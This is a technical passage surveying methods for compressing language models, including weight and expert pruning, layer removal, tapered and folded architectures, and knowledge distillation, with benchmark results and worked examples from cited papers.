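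Frantar and Alistarh used SparseGPT, their pruning method, to remove half the weights of OPT-175B, Meta's 175-billion-parameter model, in about four hours on one A100 GPU. Perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 8.35 to 8.21, a slight improvement. Deleting the smallest half of the weights by magnitude instead raised perplexity to about 43,000. The method hurt smaller models more, and the 2.7-billion-parameter version's perplexity rose from 12.47 to 13.48.

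### Weight size times input size

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, simplified the score further. Their method, Wanda, ignores the entries for pairs of inputs. The inverse Hessian's entry for input j is then 1/‖Xⱼ‖², where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the input's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared values over the calibration text. SparseGPT's w²/[H⁻¹] becomes w²‖Xⱼ‖², and taking the square root gives

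score = |w| × ‖Xⱼ‖

Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its magnitude by the norm of its input over the calibration text, and removes the weights with the lowest scores. A weight of 0.1 on an input of norm 20 scores 2.0, and a weight of 0.8 on an input of norm 1 scores 0.8, so Wanda removes the second weight, while magnitude pruning removes the first. Removing the first changes the output by a total squared error of 4 over the calibration text, compared with 0.64 for the second. Such cases are common in language models with more than about 6 billion parameters, where a few inputs are roughly 100 times larger than the rest.

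Wanda compares each weight only with others that feed the same output, removes the same fraction of weights from every output, and leaves the remaining weights unchanged. On a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, computing the pruning scores took half a second, against 203 seconds for SparseGPT. Removing half the weights lowered average accuracy on seven tests from 60.0 per cent to 54.2 with Wanda, 54.9 with SparseGPT and 46.9 with magnitude pruning. At 65 billion parameters, accuracy with Wanda fell by only 0.3 points. *Wanda++* (2025) adds gradients to the score, computing them over one region of the network at a time.

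These losses are larger on a more recent model. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, removed half the weights of Llama 3.1 8B and measured average accuracy on eight tests. Accuracy fell from 74.0 per cent to 67.5 per cent with SparseGPT and to 67.0 per cent with Wanda.

### What the zeros save

Scattered zeros save little time, because the matrix hardware in common accelerators multiplies whole blocks of numbers, zeros included. They can save memory, even though each position needs one extra bit to mark whether its weight was kept. Removing half of the 16-bit weights cuts storage from 16 bits per position to an average of 9. Frantar and Alistarh removed half the weights of OPT-175B and rounded the rest to 4 bits, which takes an average of 3 bits per position, including the markers. Perplexity was 8.29, compared with 8.68 for a version that kept all its weights at 3 bits each.

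Nvidia's chips since the A100 can skip zeros when two of every four consecutive weights are zero. Pruning to this pattern reduces accuracy. If four neighbouring weights score 9, 8, 7 and 1, an unrestricted method would probably keep the first three, but the pattern requires removing the 7 as well. The restriction lowered the accuracy of the SparseGPT version of Llama 3.1 8B from 67.5 to 59.4 per cent, and that of the Wanda version from 67.0 to 55.3.

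Sun and colleagues measured the gain in speed on an Nvidia A6000. Individual matrix multiplications ran about 1.6 times as fast, but a whole 7-billion-parameter model ran only 1.24 times as fast, taking 251 milliseconds instead of 312. A smaller unpruned model may be the better choice. The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA with the two-of-four pattern averaged 62.8 per cent without retraining, while the unpruned 30-billion-parameter LLaMA averaged 65.4. When the zeros could fall anywhere, the pruned larger model scored 1.3 points higher than the smaller one, but zeros placed that way do not make it run faster on the chip.

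### Channels and attention heads

Removing whole units leaves smaller, ordinary matrices that any chip can multiply faster. In Llama 3.1 8B, each layer's feed-forward part computes 14,336 intermediate numbers, or channels. Removing one channel deletes a row or column from each of three matrices, 12,288 weights in all. The hidden channels are the 4,096 numbers passed from layer to layer. Each layer adds its output to these numbers, so a hidden channel must be removed from every layer at once.

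Minitron, a family of pruning methods from Nvidia, scores a channel by the norm of its output on calibration text. The pruning method FLAP multiplies the variance of the channel's values by the squared size of its outgoing weights. Suppose one channel always has the value 5, another alternates between −1 and 1, and their outgoing weights are equally large. Minitron favors keeping the first channel because its values have larger magnitude, while FLAP favors the second because a constant could replace the first.

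Sheared LLaMA learns which units to remove. It multiplies each layer, attention head and channel by an adjustable number, its mask, and trains the masks together with the weights. The loss has an extra term for each kind of unit,

λ(s − s*) + φ(s − s*)²

where s is the current size and s* the target. Training also adjusts λ and φ to push the model towards the target shape. This takes a good deal more computation than scoring, because the full-size model has to train while the masks settle.

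Pruning attention heads can shrink the key-value cache as well as the weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, each layer has eight key/value heads, each shared by four query heads. Removing one key/value head and its four query heads shrinks that layer's cache by an eighth. Xu and colleagues kept all the heads when they applied Minitron's width pruning, so the cache stayed the same size.

They also compared the methods before and after retraining. They trained a model with the Llama 3.1 8B design on 200 billion tokens, pruned it to about 4.5 billion parameters in several ways, and retrained each version on 50 billion more tokens. The unpruned model had a perplexity of 9.0 on Wikipedia text and an average accuracy of 68.6 per cent.

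| Method | Perplexity, just pruned | Perplexity, retrained | Accuracy, just pruned | Accuracy, retrained | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron, channels | 36,762 | 9.01 | 33.5% | 66.3% | 1.4× |
| FLAP, channels and heads | 57.0 | 7.97 | 48.6% | 66.5% | 1.5× |
| Sheared LLaMA, channels | 15.2 | 8.63 | 63.3% | 65.9% | 1.4× |
| Wanda, two of four | 67.1 | 9.15 | 56.0% | 66.7% | 1.0× |
| SparseGPT, two of four | 20.3 | 8.90 | 60.9% | 66.7% | 1.0× |
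| Wanda, scattered | 15.0 | 8.37 | 64.3% | 68.1% | 1.0× |
| SparseGPT, scattered | 11.9 | 8.44 | 65.4% | 67.5% | 1.0× |

The methods' accuracies spanned 32 points just after pruning but only about two after retraining. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences in the last accuracy column mean little. The retrained models had also seen 50 billion more tokens, which explains how some of them could end with a lower perplexity than the unpruned model.

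The speeds are for training steps on Google's TPU v4, which can't exploit the two-of-four pattern. Removing channels with Minitron cut the arithmetic by 42 per cent but made each step only 1.4 times as fast. When a chip generates text for one user, the time depends mainly on reading the weights, so the speedup could approach 1.8 times, the ratio of 8.0 billion weights to 4.5 billion.

Higher pruning ratios reduce accuracy more. With Minitron's channel pruning and the same retraining, average accuracy was 64.9 per cent at 3.1 billion parameters, 61.0 at 2.0 billion and 59.3 at 1.5 billion. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) describes pruning a Polish language model with structured pruning, then using distillation to recover performance.

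### Experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, the natural unit to remove is a whole expert. In each layer, a router chooses which experts process each token. If a layer has 128 experts and uses 8 per token, removing 64 halves the memory needed for experts but leaves the arithmetic the same, because each token still uses 8. Generation for one user hardly speeds up either. A large batch can run faster, because its tokens together use most of the experts, and there are now fewer to fetch from memory.

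How often the router picks an expert is a poor guide to whether it can be pruned, because an expert for a rare programming language may receive few tokens but be indispensable for those. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) scores each expert by multiplying its gate value by the norm of its output, then averaging the product over only the tokens that reach it. A busy expert with a typical gate value of 0.05 and output norm of 2 scores 0.1. A rarely used one with a gate value of 0.5 and output norm of 4 scores 2.0, so the method keeps it.

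The main alternative to pruning experts is to average similar ones together. Lasby's team proved that this merging introduces an error that can't be removed, because the router can no longer mix the original experts in different proportions for each token and can only scale a fixed blend of them. In their tests on models with 20 billion to 1 trillion parameters, pruning did better than merging on tasks where the model had to write its answers. Two large open models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2, kept nearly all their ability to write code and use software tools after half their experts were removed.

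Coding tests would not reveal lost facts, though, and removing half the experts should nearly halve the model's capacity for them.

### Why trained networks tolerate pruning

Part of the explanation is redundancy, as in the example where one weight took over the function of another. The distribution of weight sizes also matters. If the weights in a layer follow a bell curve, deleting the smallest half removes only 7 per cent of their total squared size, compared with 50 per cent if they were all equally large.

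Barsbey, Sefidgaran and colleagues (2021), in *Heavy Tails in SGD and Compressibility of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, studied heavy-tailed weights, whose sizes are even more extreme. The chance that such a weight exceeds x falls only as x^(−α), with a tail index α below 2, so a few very large weights make up nearly all of the total. Barsbey and colleagues proved that the relative error from deleting any fixed fraction of the smallest weights shrinks towards zero as the network grows.

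The theorem requires the weights in each layer to be nearly independent and to follow the same heavy-tailed distribution. Earlier theory suggests that gradient descent produces heavy tails when the learning rate is high relative to the batch size, but Barsbey and colleagues assumed that training produces weights that meet the theorem's conditions and left the proof for later. In their experiments, networks with heavier tails did survive more pruning. The networks were image classifiers with 9 to 27 million parameters, trained by plain gradient descent rather than Adam. Removing whole units from the fully connected networks worked poorly, although the theory also covers that case.

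The rate also depends heavily on α. For a layer of n weights, the deleted half's share of the total squared size shrinks roughly as n^(1 − 2/α). At α = 1.5, making the layer 8 times larger halves the share. One layer in the experiments had an α of about 1.95, and it would have to be about 500 billion times larger to halve the share. So the limit theorem can't be the main reason such layers tolerate pruning.

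*A Theoretical Understanding of Neural Network Compression from Sparse Linear Approximation* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a bound on the error from pruning a particular trained network of finite size. The bound depends on how concentrated each unit's incoming weights are, measured by t = (Σ|w|^q)^(1/q), where q is between 0 and 1. For weights of a given overall size, t is small when a few of them dominate. Keeping only a unit's best m inputs and adjusting their weights adds an error of at most a constant times t × m^(1/2 − 1/q). With q = 0.5, doubling m cuts this bound by a factor of 2.8. But the contributions from earlier layers are multiplied by the t of every later layer, so the bound can be too large to be useful in a deep network.

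Models trained for longer also seem to lose more accuracy when pruned. Xu and colleagues pruned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and their own version, trained on 200 billion. When SparseGPT removed half the weights, Meta's model lost 6.5 points of accuracy and theirs lost 3.2. With the two-of-four pattern, the losses were 14.6 and 7.7 points. This fits the finding by Springer and colleagues that long pretraining makes a model more fragile. However, the two models were trained on different text, and pruning with Wanda raised the perplexity of the less trained one by a larger factor.

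### Choices when pruning

**Calibration data.** Frantar and Alistarh used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from a general web collection. Wanda needs less data because it estimates one norm per input rather than a whole matrix. The pruned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA had a perplexity of 7.66 with one passage and 7.26 with 128. The subject of the passages may be more important than their number. An input that is active only in Kazakh text has a norm near zero on English passages, so Wanda will delete even the large weights on that input. Lasby's team found that models pruned using general web text often lost the ability to write working code, while calibrating on code preserved it.

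Optimal Brain Damage alternates between deleting a few weights and retraining, so that its curvature estimates stay accurate. SparseGPT and Wanda normally prune in one step, which works for up to about half the weights in models the size of LLaMA 7B. Removing 70 per cent of that model's weights with Wanda raised its perplexity from 5.68 to 84.5. Correcting the surviving weights reduced this to 29.65, which is still far too high for the model to be useful.

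**Ratios for each layer.** Both methods remove the same fraction from every layer except the token embeddings and the output layer, which they leave unpruned. When Frantar and Alistarh pruned only two-thirds of a model to the two-of-four pattern, leaving the last third unpruned gave the best results. Yang and colleagues instead set a separate ratio for each unit, and pruned units with more concentrated weights more heavily. Ratios that vary between layers make most sense for scattered weights and feed-forward channels, because hidden channels have to match across the whole model.

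Retraining can recover some of the accuracy lost to pruning. Sun and colleagues used Wanda to prune LLaMA 7B to the two-of-four pattern, which reduced its accuracy from 60.0 to 48.5 per cent. Training a low-rank adapter for 12 hours on one chip raised accuracy to 54.5 per cent. Alternatively, retraining the full model for three days on four chips raised it to 56.2 per cent. The adapter has to stay separate at deployment because adding it to the pruned matrix would fill in the zeros.

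Most of the recovery from pruning comes early in retraining. When Xu and colleagues removed channels from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Minitron, perplexity rose from 5.8 to 182. Retraining lowered it to 8.5 after 10 billion tokens, 7.5 after 50 billion and 7.0 after 500 billion. The first 10 billion tokens take about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 1/2,000 of the compute used to train Llama 3 8B.

### How mistakes show

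Perplexity just after pruning can make a model look worse or better than it will be after retraining. Minitron's perplexity was 36,762 just after pruning but recovered to 9.01. Xu and colleagues chose the exact shapes of their channel-pruned models by the loss before retraining, so other shapes might have ended up better.

A pruned model with good perplexity can still generate unusable text. Perplexity is measured by giving the model the correct preceding words at every step, but during generation the model also reads its own earlier mistakes. If pruning raises the chance of a derailing error from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent per token, the chance of completing 500 tokens without one falls from 61 to 8 per cent. Evaluation should therefore include long generated answers, some of them on subjects and in languages that the calibration text left out.

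A single benchmark can also hide damage. After pruning to the two-of-four pattern, OPT-175B improved from 75.6 to 80.9 per cent at supplying the last word of a passage, but its score on hard science questions fell from 43.9 to 39.3. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 37.8 per cent on a yes-or-no reading test immediately after channel pruning with Minitron. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, and answering "no" every time would score about 37.8.

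## Removing whole layers

The largest piece a developer can prune from a transformer is a whole layer, including its attention and feed-forward parts. Removing a quarter of the layers cuts the weights, arithmetic and key-value cache by roughly a quarter. Several well-known models can lose a quarter or more of their layers with hardly any effect on multiple-choice tests, but other abilities decline when far fewer layers are removed.

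### Why a model works with a layer missing

A transformer layer doesn't replace the vector of numbers it receives for each token. It computes a correction and adds it to that vector, an arrangement called a residual connection:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(xₗ)

Here xₗ is the vector entering layer l, and fₗ(xₗ) is the correction. The last layer's output is the token's embedding plus the sum of all the corrections. Deleting a layer removes one term from the sum, and the next layer still receives a vector of the right size with most of the same contents.

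Each correction depends on the earlier ones, though, because a layer computes it from everything added before. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, therefore expected removing layers to do little harm where the vector changes little from layer to layer, and less harm near the end of the network, where fewer later layers receive the altered vector.

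### Measuring how little a layer does

Gromov and colleagues look for a block of consecutive layers that hardly turns the vector:

1. Choose n, the number of layers to remove.
2. Run sample text through the model. For each passage, record the last token's vector as it enters each layer. (Only the last token's vector depends on the whole passage.)
3. For each possible starting layer l, measure the angle between the vector entering layer l and the vector entering layer l + n. Divide it by 180 degrees and average over the passages. The result, the angular distance, is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 0.5 for vectors at right angles.
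4. Delete the block with the smallest distance, and feed the vector that used to enter it straight into the layer after it.
5. If necessary, repair the join with brief recovery training.

*ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) scores each layer separately by its block influence, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the layer's input and output, averaged over all the tokens in a sample of text. It then deletes the layers with the lowest scores, which need not be adjacent.

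Suppose the vector is (10, 0) and a layer adds (0, 1). The vector turns by 5.7 degrees, so the angular distance is 0.03 and the block influence is 0.005. If the layer adds (5, 0) instead, both measures are zero, even though the vector is now 50% longer. Deleting that layer would make every later correction larger relative to the vector, an effect that neither measure captures.

The sample text and objective matter too. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) cites a finding by Kim and colleagues that, in Llama and Qwen models, the calibration objective can substantially change which layers look redundant.

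### How many layers can go

Gromov and colleagues pruned seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters and 32 to 80 layers. As they removed more layers, accuracy on MMLU stayed nearly flat and then dropped abruptly to 25 per cent, the score for guessing. The drop came once they had removed 45 to 55 per cent of the layers in the Llama 2 family, 35 per cent in Mistral 7B, 25 per cent in Phi-2 and 20 per cent in the Qwen models.

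To recover performance after removing layers, they trained low-rank adapters on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text, at most about 1/6,000 of what Meta used to train Llama 2. This improved MMLU results only modestly but greatly reduced the loss on ordinary text. Without recovery training, the loss jumped to the level of random guessing at about the same point that MMLU accuracy did, whereas with it the loss rose slowly and steadily as more layers were removed, with no jump even where MMLU accuracy collapsed.

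After recovery training, the much simpler rule of deleting the deepest layers except the last did almost as well as choosing layers by angular distance. In most models, deleting the last layer does more harm than deleting the other deep layers. When Men and colleagues deleted it from Llama 2 7B, perplexity rose from 7.6 to 13.4, but deleting only its attention part raised perplexity to just 7.65. They suspect that the layer's feed-forward part works together with the final step that turns the vector into token probabilities.

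Men and colleagues removed layers containing about a quarter of the parameters from four models. Without recovery training, the models kept 85 to 92 per cent of their average score on 13 tests, but some individual scores fell much further. Llama 2 7B lost little on MMLU, falling from 45.4 to 44.0, but its score for summarising news articles fell from 19.4 to 0.67. Replacing the missing layers with small modules and retraining raised the summarisation score only to 4.9.

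The speedup was also modest. Removing nine of the 32 layers from a 4-bit version of the same model raised throughput by 19 per cent. The MMLU score didn't fall, but perplexity rose from 8.0 to 40.8.

### Reasoning fails first

Gromov and colleagues found that removing any layers from Llama 2 70B lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*. They removed a quarter of the layers from Llama 3.1 8B and fine-tuned it on answers written by the original model. The pruned model regained about 90 per cent of the original accuracy on multiple-choice tests but only 63 per cent on tasks where it had to write the answer.

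To make recovery easier, they then trained all the pruned models' weights on GSM8K's own practice problems. Pruning had cut Llama's score from 79.3 per cent to 0.9 per cent, and this training raised it to 51.5 per cent. A Qwen model's score had fallen from 89.4 per cent to 2.1 per cent and recovered to 65.2 per cent.

Long answers give a model more chances to go wrong, but that isn't the only cause. Shrestha and colleagues also asked for the answers to sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, where the model has to produce only one digit. Average accuracy across three models fell from 72.5 to 29 per cent and recovered to 51.1. (In a longer problem, one pruned model multiplied 32 by 6 and got 364.)

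More recovery training may help, but the evidence is discouraging. Nvidia's Minitron team removed half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, trained the smaller model on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the original, and released it. Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned the released version further, but it scored only 23.9 per cent on GSM8K and did badly on the one-digit sums. Nvidia reported better results after additional training on mathematics and code, which the released version had not had.

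Models that reason at length before answering are more fragile still. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, allowed Qwen3-8B between 512 and 8,192 tokens of reasoning on hard mathematics and science questions. The intact model improved as its allowance grew. With two or three of its 36 layers gone, its accuracy dropped sharply and extra reasoning hardly helped. (The paper's accounts of removing a single layer conflict: the introduction describes a collapse on competition mathematics, while the detailed results show the model still gaining from longer reasoning.)

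Pruned models often got stuck repeating a step or rechecking a correct result. Fine-tuning on 10,000 worked solutions recovered some of the lost performance, but the gap between the pruned and original models widened as the allowance grew. Wang and colleagues point out that retraining at a much larger scale might work better.

A model that usually fails might still succeed given enough tries. In *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, Song and Zheng (2026) tested this by pruning two recent mixture-of-experts models, without recovery training, and allowing up to 2,048 tries at each mathematics problem and 512 at each programming problem. The models solved as many problems as before with half their experts removed, but only 9.4 and 5.4 per cent as many with half their layers removed. Removing experts leaves the computation for each token almost unchanged, while removing layers cuts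 it, so the comparison suggests that solving these problems depends more on computation than on stored parameters.

Song and Zheng also found that a model's answers can get shorter as its performance gets worse. On competition mathematics, removing 60 per cent of one model's layers instead of 30 per cent cut its average answer from 7,806 tokens to 1,564, and the share of problems it solved within 512 tries fell from 5.6 per cent to zero.

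### Three explanations for removable layers

Whether the removable layers were needed for training depends on why they are removable. Three explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction for the pruned model | Prediction for models trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| The layers helped optimization and then became unnecessary | It matches the original on every task after brief recovery training | Shallow models learn worse than deep ones, even when they could represent the same function |
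| The layers make small refinements that many benchmarks miss | It loses a little on most text and more on tasks that need exact steps | The loss falls gradually as depth increases |
| Training left the layers underused | It loses little | A shallower, wider model does as well, and a change in design makes the deep layers more useful |

*The Curse of Depth* (2025) argues that deeper layers are underused because of pre-layer normalization (pre-norm), the usual design. Pre-norm rescales the copy of the running vector that each layer uses, but not the running vector itself. As *Void in Language Models* (2025) summarises the argument, the variance of the running vector can grow exponentially with depth. The deeper layers then pass their input through almost unchanged and contribute little to training.

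Men and colleagues work out a milder version for a network with random starting weights. The corrections have about the same length at every depth, while the running vector's length grows with the square root of the number of layers. The vector is about twice as long as a correction after 4 layers and about eight times as long after 64. A correction at right angles to the vector would therefore turn it by about 27 degrees after 4 layers and about 7 degrees after 64.

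Low block influence therefore results partly from the network's design, even before training. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found the same pattern during training. Among pre-norm models of equal width, the deeper ones had higher variance at the last layer and used their layers less effectively.

### What models of different depths show

The optimization explanation fits the evidence worst. If the layers had served only training, recovery training should have restored arithmetic as well as exam scores. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) also found that adding layers beyond a critical depth makes the trained model worse, so those layers probably weren't helping optimization. The critical depth grows only as the 0.44 power of the width, so doubling the width raises it by about 36 per cent. If the result holds above 7 billion parameters, models such as GPT-3 and LLaMA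 are 3.6 to 4.9 times deeper than their critical depth.

The critical depth varies between experiments, however. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), which compares designs of up to 512 layers, pre-norm models improved up to 256 layers and then got worse.

The small-refinements explanation has more support. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) found that the part of the loss that comes from limited depth is inversely proportional to the number of layers, so halving the layers doubles it. The paper suggests this is because many layers do similar work and their errors partly cancel when added together, just as averaging several rough measurements gives a better one. This would explain why the loss in Gromov's experiments rose steadily as layers were removed.

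*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reached a similar view by skipping one layer at a time and measuring the effect on the layers after it. Layers in the second half of the network depended very little on one another, although nearly all of them affected next-token prediction. The researchers also trained linear maps between the layers of a shallow model and a separately trained deep one. Layers matched best at the same relative depth, so the deep model seemed to spread the same computation over more layers rather than add new stages. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found underused layers across Qwen models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, but reported that its measures were somewhat unstable.

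Changing the normalization can make the deep layers contribute more. *SiameseNorm* (2026) introduces a design that periodically rescales the running vector. Removing a single layer from such a model raised the loss more than it did in a pre-norm model, and the difference was also pronounced on arithmetic. *DepthBench* (2026) found that whether shifting parameters from width to depth improves a model depends strongly on the design of its residual connections.

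But variance may be only part of the cause, since controlling it isn't always enough. *The Curse of Depth* proposed shrinking each layer's normalized input according to the layer's depth. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tried this in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters and found no improvement in how the models used their later layers. Models that started shallow and gained layers during training did use their later layers more.

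The last two explanations can both be true. Deep layers in current models seem to do real but repetitive work, and a different design or training schedule could make each layer contribute more. If so, removing these layers takes away some of the model's ability, and the deep network was more than a temporary aid to learning.

### Training that prepares for removal

A developer who expects to remove layers can train the network to tolerate it. Stochastic depth, which Huang and colleagues introduced for image networks in 2016, skips randomly chosen layers at each training step and runs every layer at inference. The residual connection carries the vector past the skipped layers.

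Fan, Grave and Joulin adapted the idea to transformers in 2019 as LayerDrop, so that developers could delete layers afterwards without recovery training. If training skips each layer one-fifth of the time, a 30-layer model runs 24 layers on average, so each step needs less computation. The same weights also learn to work at many depths, because no layer can depend on a particular neighbour being present. But skipping layers too often can weaken the full network, since each layer trains less often and receives incomplete input. Gromov and colleagues suggest that such training might also make the layers contribute more evenly.

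### Making the later layers smaller

If later layers do less, a designer could give them fewer parameters from the start. Bayat, Behrouz and Courville tested this in *Tapered Language Models* (2026) on a 440-million-parameter transformer. They divided the layers into three groups and varied the feed-forward width of each, keeping the total parameter count fixed. With equal widths, perplexity was 16.28. Making the early layers wider and the late ones narrower lowered it to 15.96, while the reverse raised it to 17.29. Widening the middle layers gave 16.61.

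A smooth taper did better. The best one followed half a cosine wave, from 1.5 times the standard width in the first layer to 0.5 times in the last, and reached a perplexity of 14.44. With a standard width of 4,096, the layers would have 6,144 channels at the start, about 5,540 a quarter of the way through, 4,096 in the middle and 2,048 at the end. Training and inference each take as many FLOPs as they would with equal widths.

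Bayat and colleagues used the same taper on larger models without adjusting it, and the gains were smaller:

| Transformer | Perplexity on Wikipedia text, equal widths | Tapered | Average accuracy, equal widths | Tapered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 760 million parameters, 50 billion tokens | 21.86 | 21.42 | 52.3% | 52.8% |
| 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 17.39 | 17.17 | 56.1% | 56.4% |

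Tapering also raised average accuracy in three other designs at both sizes, so the direction of the effect is fairly consistent. But the largest of these models is small by current standards, and the 1.84-point drop was measured on a different test text from the one in the table.

To find a possible reason, the researchers examined the GPT-2 models, whose layers all have the same width. In the second half of each network, the feed-forward corrections pointed increasingly in the direction of the vector they were added to. They mostly reinforced what was already there, so a wide feed-forward part had less new information to add. Tapering keeps every layer and the same total number of parameters, but it suggests that some of the width in ordinary late layers was unnecessary even during training.

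### Folding several layers into one

Another approach is to keep the depth but store fewer distinct layers. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Unfolding A Few Structures for The Many*, did this with a speech-recognition network that normally has 12 layers and 44.6 million parameters. Their version stores 6 layers and runs each twice. They train it at depths of 6 and 12 together, and the shallow version also learns to match the deep one's output.

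On average, the ordinary 12-layer network got 12.86 per cent of words wrong and an ordinary 6-layer network 13.83 per cent. The folded network, with the same 28.8 million parameters as the 6-layer one, got 12.64 per cent wrong when it ran at full depth. It therefore didn't need the extra parameters even for learning, as long as it did as much computation as the 12-layer network. Each training step ran the network at two depths, though.

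Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Folding Language Models into Themselves*, applied folding to a language model that had already been through training. Their method, Concertina, turns the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B into 18 blocks and runs each block twice:

1. Group the layers into adjacent pairs. The block starts with the weights of the first layer in the pair.
2. For each weight matrix, subtract the first layer's version from the second's, and approximate the difference by a product of two thin matrices of rank 64. Add this correction when the block runs for the second time.
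3. Keep separate normalization scales for the two runs, and add a small gate that adjusts the size of the correction for each token.
4. Train all the weights to match the original model's predictions.

Pairs reduce the model from 4.02 to 2.27 billion stored parameters. Groups of three would reduce it to 1.70 billion, but Zhang and colleagues give no test scores for that version. As a control, they deleted 17 of the 36 layers and trained the remaining 19 with the same method on the same 20 billion tokens.

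| Model | Stored parameters | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.02 billion | 67.1% | 87.9% | 56.6% |
| 19 layers kept, 20 billion tokens | 2.31 billion | 43.4% | 1.7% | 3.8% |
| Folded, the same 20 billion tokens | 2.27 billion | 53.3% | 71.8% | 40.8% |
| Folded, 22 billion tokens of a better mixture | 2.27 billion | 55.6% | 78.8% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.72 billion | 55.7% | 71.0% | 46.0% |

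The two models trained on the same 20 billion tokens are almost the same size, and both started from Qwen3-4B's weights. The shallow model often worked out the right value but then repeated itself without stating an answer. Mathematical reasoning therefore seems to need the removed layers' computation much more than their separate weights. The difference between neighbouring layers' weights is larger than either layer's own weights. Neighbouring layers' corrections to the running vector are more alike, with an average cosine of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for layers 18 apart.

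Zhang and colleagues emphasise that Qwen3-1.7B trained on more than a thousand times as many tokens as the folded model, 36 trillion in all, but the folded model started from weights that had already taken 36 trillion tokens to train. The folded model also has about a third more parameters than Qwen3-1.7B and does much more arithmetic per token.

Folding shrinks the weights from about 8 GB to 4.5 GB at 16 bits. The model still runs 36 layers, so it does as much arithmetic and needs as large a key-value cache as before. Generation for one user may not be faster. A block's weights take up about 200 MB and an A100 has only about 40 MB of on-chip cache, so the chip would normally have to fetch them again for the second run. Zhang and colleagues did not measure speed.

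The folded model can also store fewer facts. Compared with Qwen3-4B, it lost 12.6 points more on recall questions than on calculation questions. Qwen3-8B, folded in groups of three to 3.68 billion parameters, kept 83 per cent of its GSM8K score but only 58 per cent of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

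## Distilling into a smaller network

Pruning and layer removal keep part of the trained network. Distillation instead trains a separate student network to imitate the teacher's outputs, so the student can have any size and design. But the student needs its own full training run, so distillation is worthwhile only if it produces a better student than ordinary training with the same compute.

### The loss and the temperature

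A network's last layer gives every possible answer a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Distillation adds a temperature τ to the softmax, so that an answer with logit zₐ gets the probability

exp(zₐ/τ) / Σ exp(z/τ)

where the sum runs over all the answers. Suppose the teacher's logits for three answers are 4, 2 and 0. At temperature 1, the usual setting, the probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At temperature 2 they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order stays the same, but the wrong answers now carry enough weight to affect the student's training.

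The student processes the same example as the teacher, at the same temperature, and only the student's weights change. Its loss combines two terms:

loss = (1 − λ) × (−log q_y) + λτ² × (−Σ pₐ log qₐ)

The first term is the ordinary loss, where q_y is the student's probability for the correct answer y at temperature 1. In the second term, pₐ and qₐ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for answer a at temperature τ, and the term is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The setting λ divides the weight between the two terms. The factor τ² compensates for the higher temperature, which shrinks the second term's gradients by a factor of about τ². After training, the student runs at temperature 1 without the teacher.

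Now suppose the student's logits are 4, 0 and 2, so that it ranks the right answer first but reverses the teacher's order for the two wrong answers. Its ordinary loss is the same as the teacher's. Ordinary training would lower both wrong logits, the third more than the second. Distillation would raise the second and lower the third. The gradient for each has a magnitude of 0.10 at temperature 1 and 0.31 at temperature 2.

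At very high temperatures, distillation amounts to matching the teacher's logits, including those for answers to which the teacher assigns almost no probability. A small student may lack the capacity to match them all. When Hinton and colleagues trained a digit-recognising student with 300 or more units per layer, all temperatures above 8 gave similar results, but when they cut it to 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best.

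### Why the teacher's outputs help

Hinton and colleagues emphasised the information in the probabilities a network gives to wrong answers. A network may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of showing a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times higher than the one it gives to a carrot. To see how much a student could learn from these probabilities, they removed every 3 from its training images. The student then misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because its bias against answering "3" was too strong. With that bias corrected, it misread only 14. They chose the correction using the test set, so the result is slightly optimistic. The student had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave for images of other digits.

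Another explanation is that the teacher's outputs are less noisy than real data. Suppose a certain word comes next 60 per cent of the time in some context. Each real example records the word as either present (1) or absent (0), so a single example estimates the probability with an average squared error of 0.24. A teacher that always gives the word a probability of 0.65 has a squared error of only 0.0025. The student would have to average about 96 real examples to do as well. With more examples, real text gives a better estimate, because its average keeps approaching 0.60 while the teacher stays at 0.65. Menon and colleagues formalized this kind of trade-off in 2020.

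Mobahi and colleagues argued in the same year that distillation acts as regularization, discouraging the student from fitting accidental features of its training examples. This would explain why a student can outperform a teacher of the same design. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, observed such a student when they distilled ResNet-56, an image network, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. When they added synthetic images to the distillation data, the student copied the teacher more closely and its accuracy fell towards the teacher's, because its advantage had come from copying imperfectly.

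These explanations could all be true, and only the first requires the teacher to have learned something the student could not have learned from the same data.

### Students that fail to match their teachers

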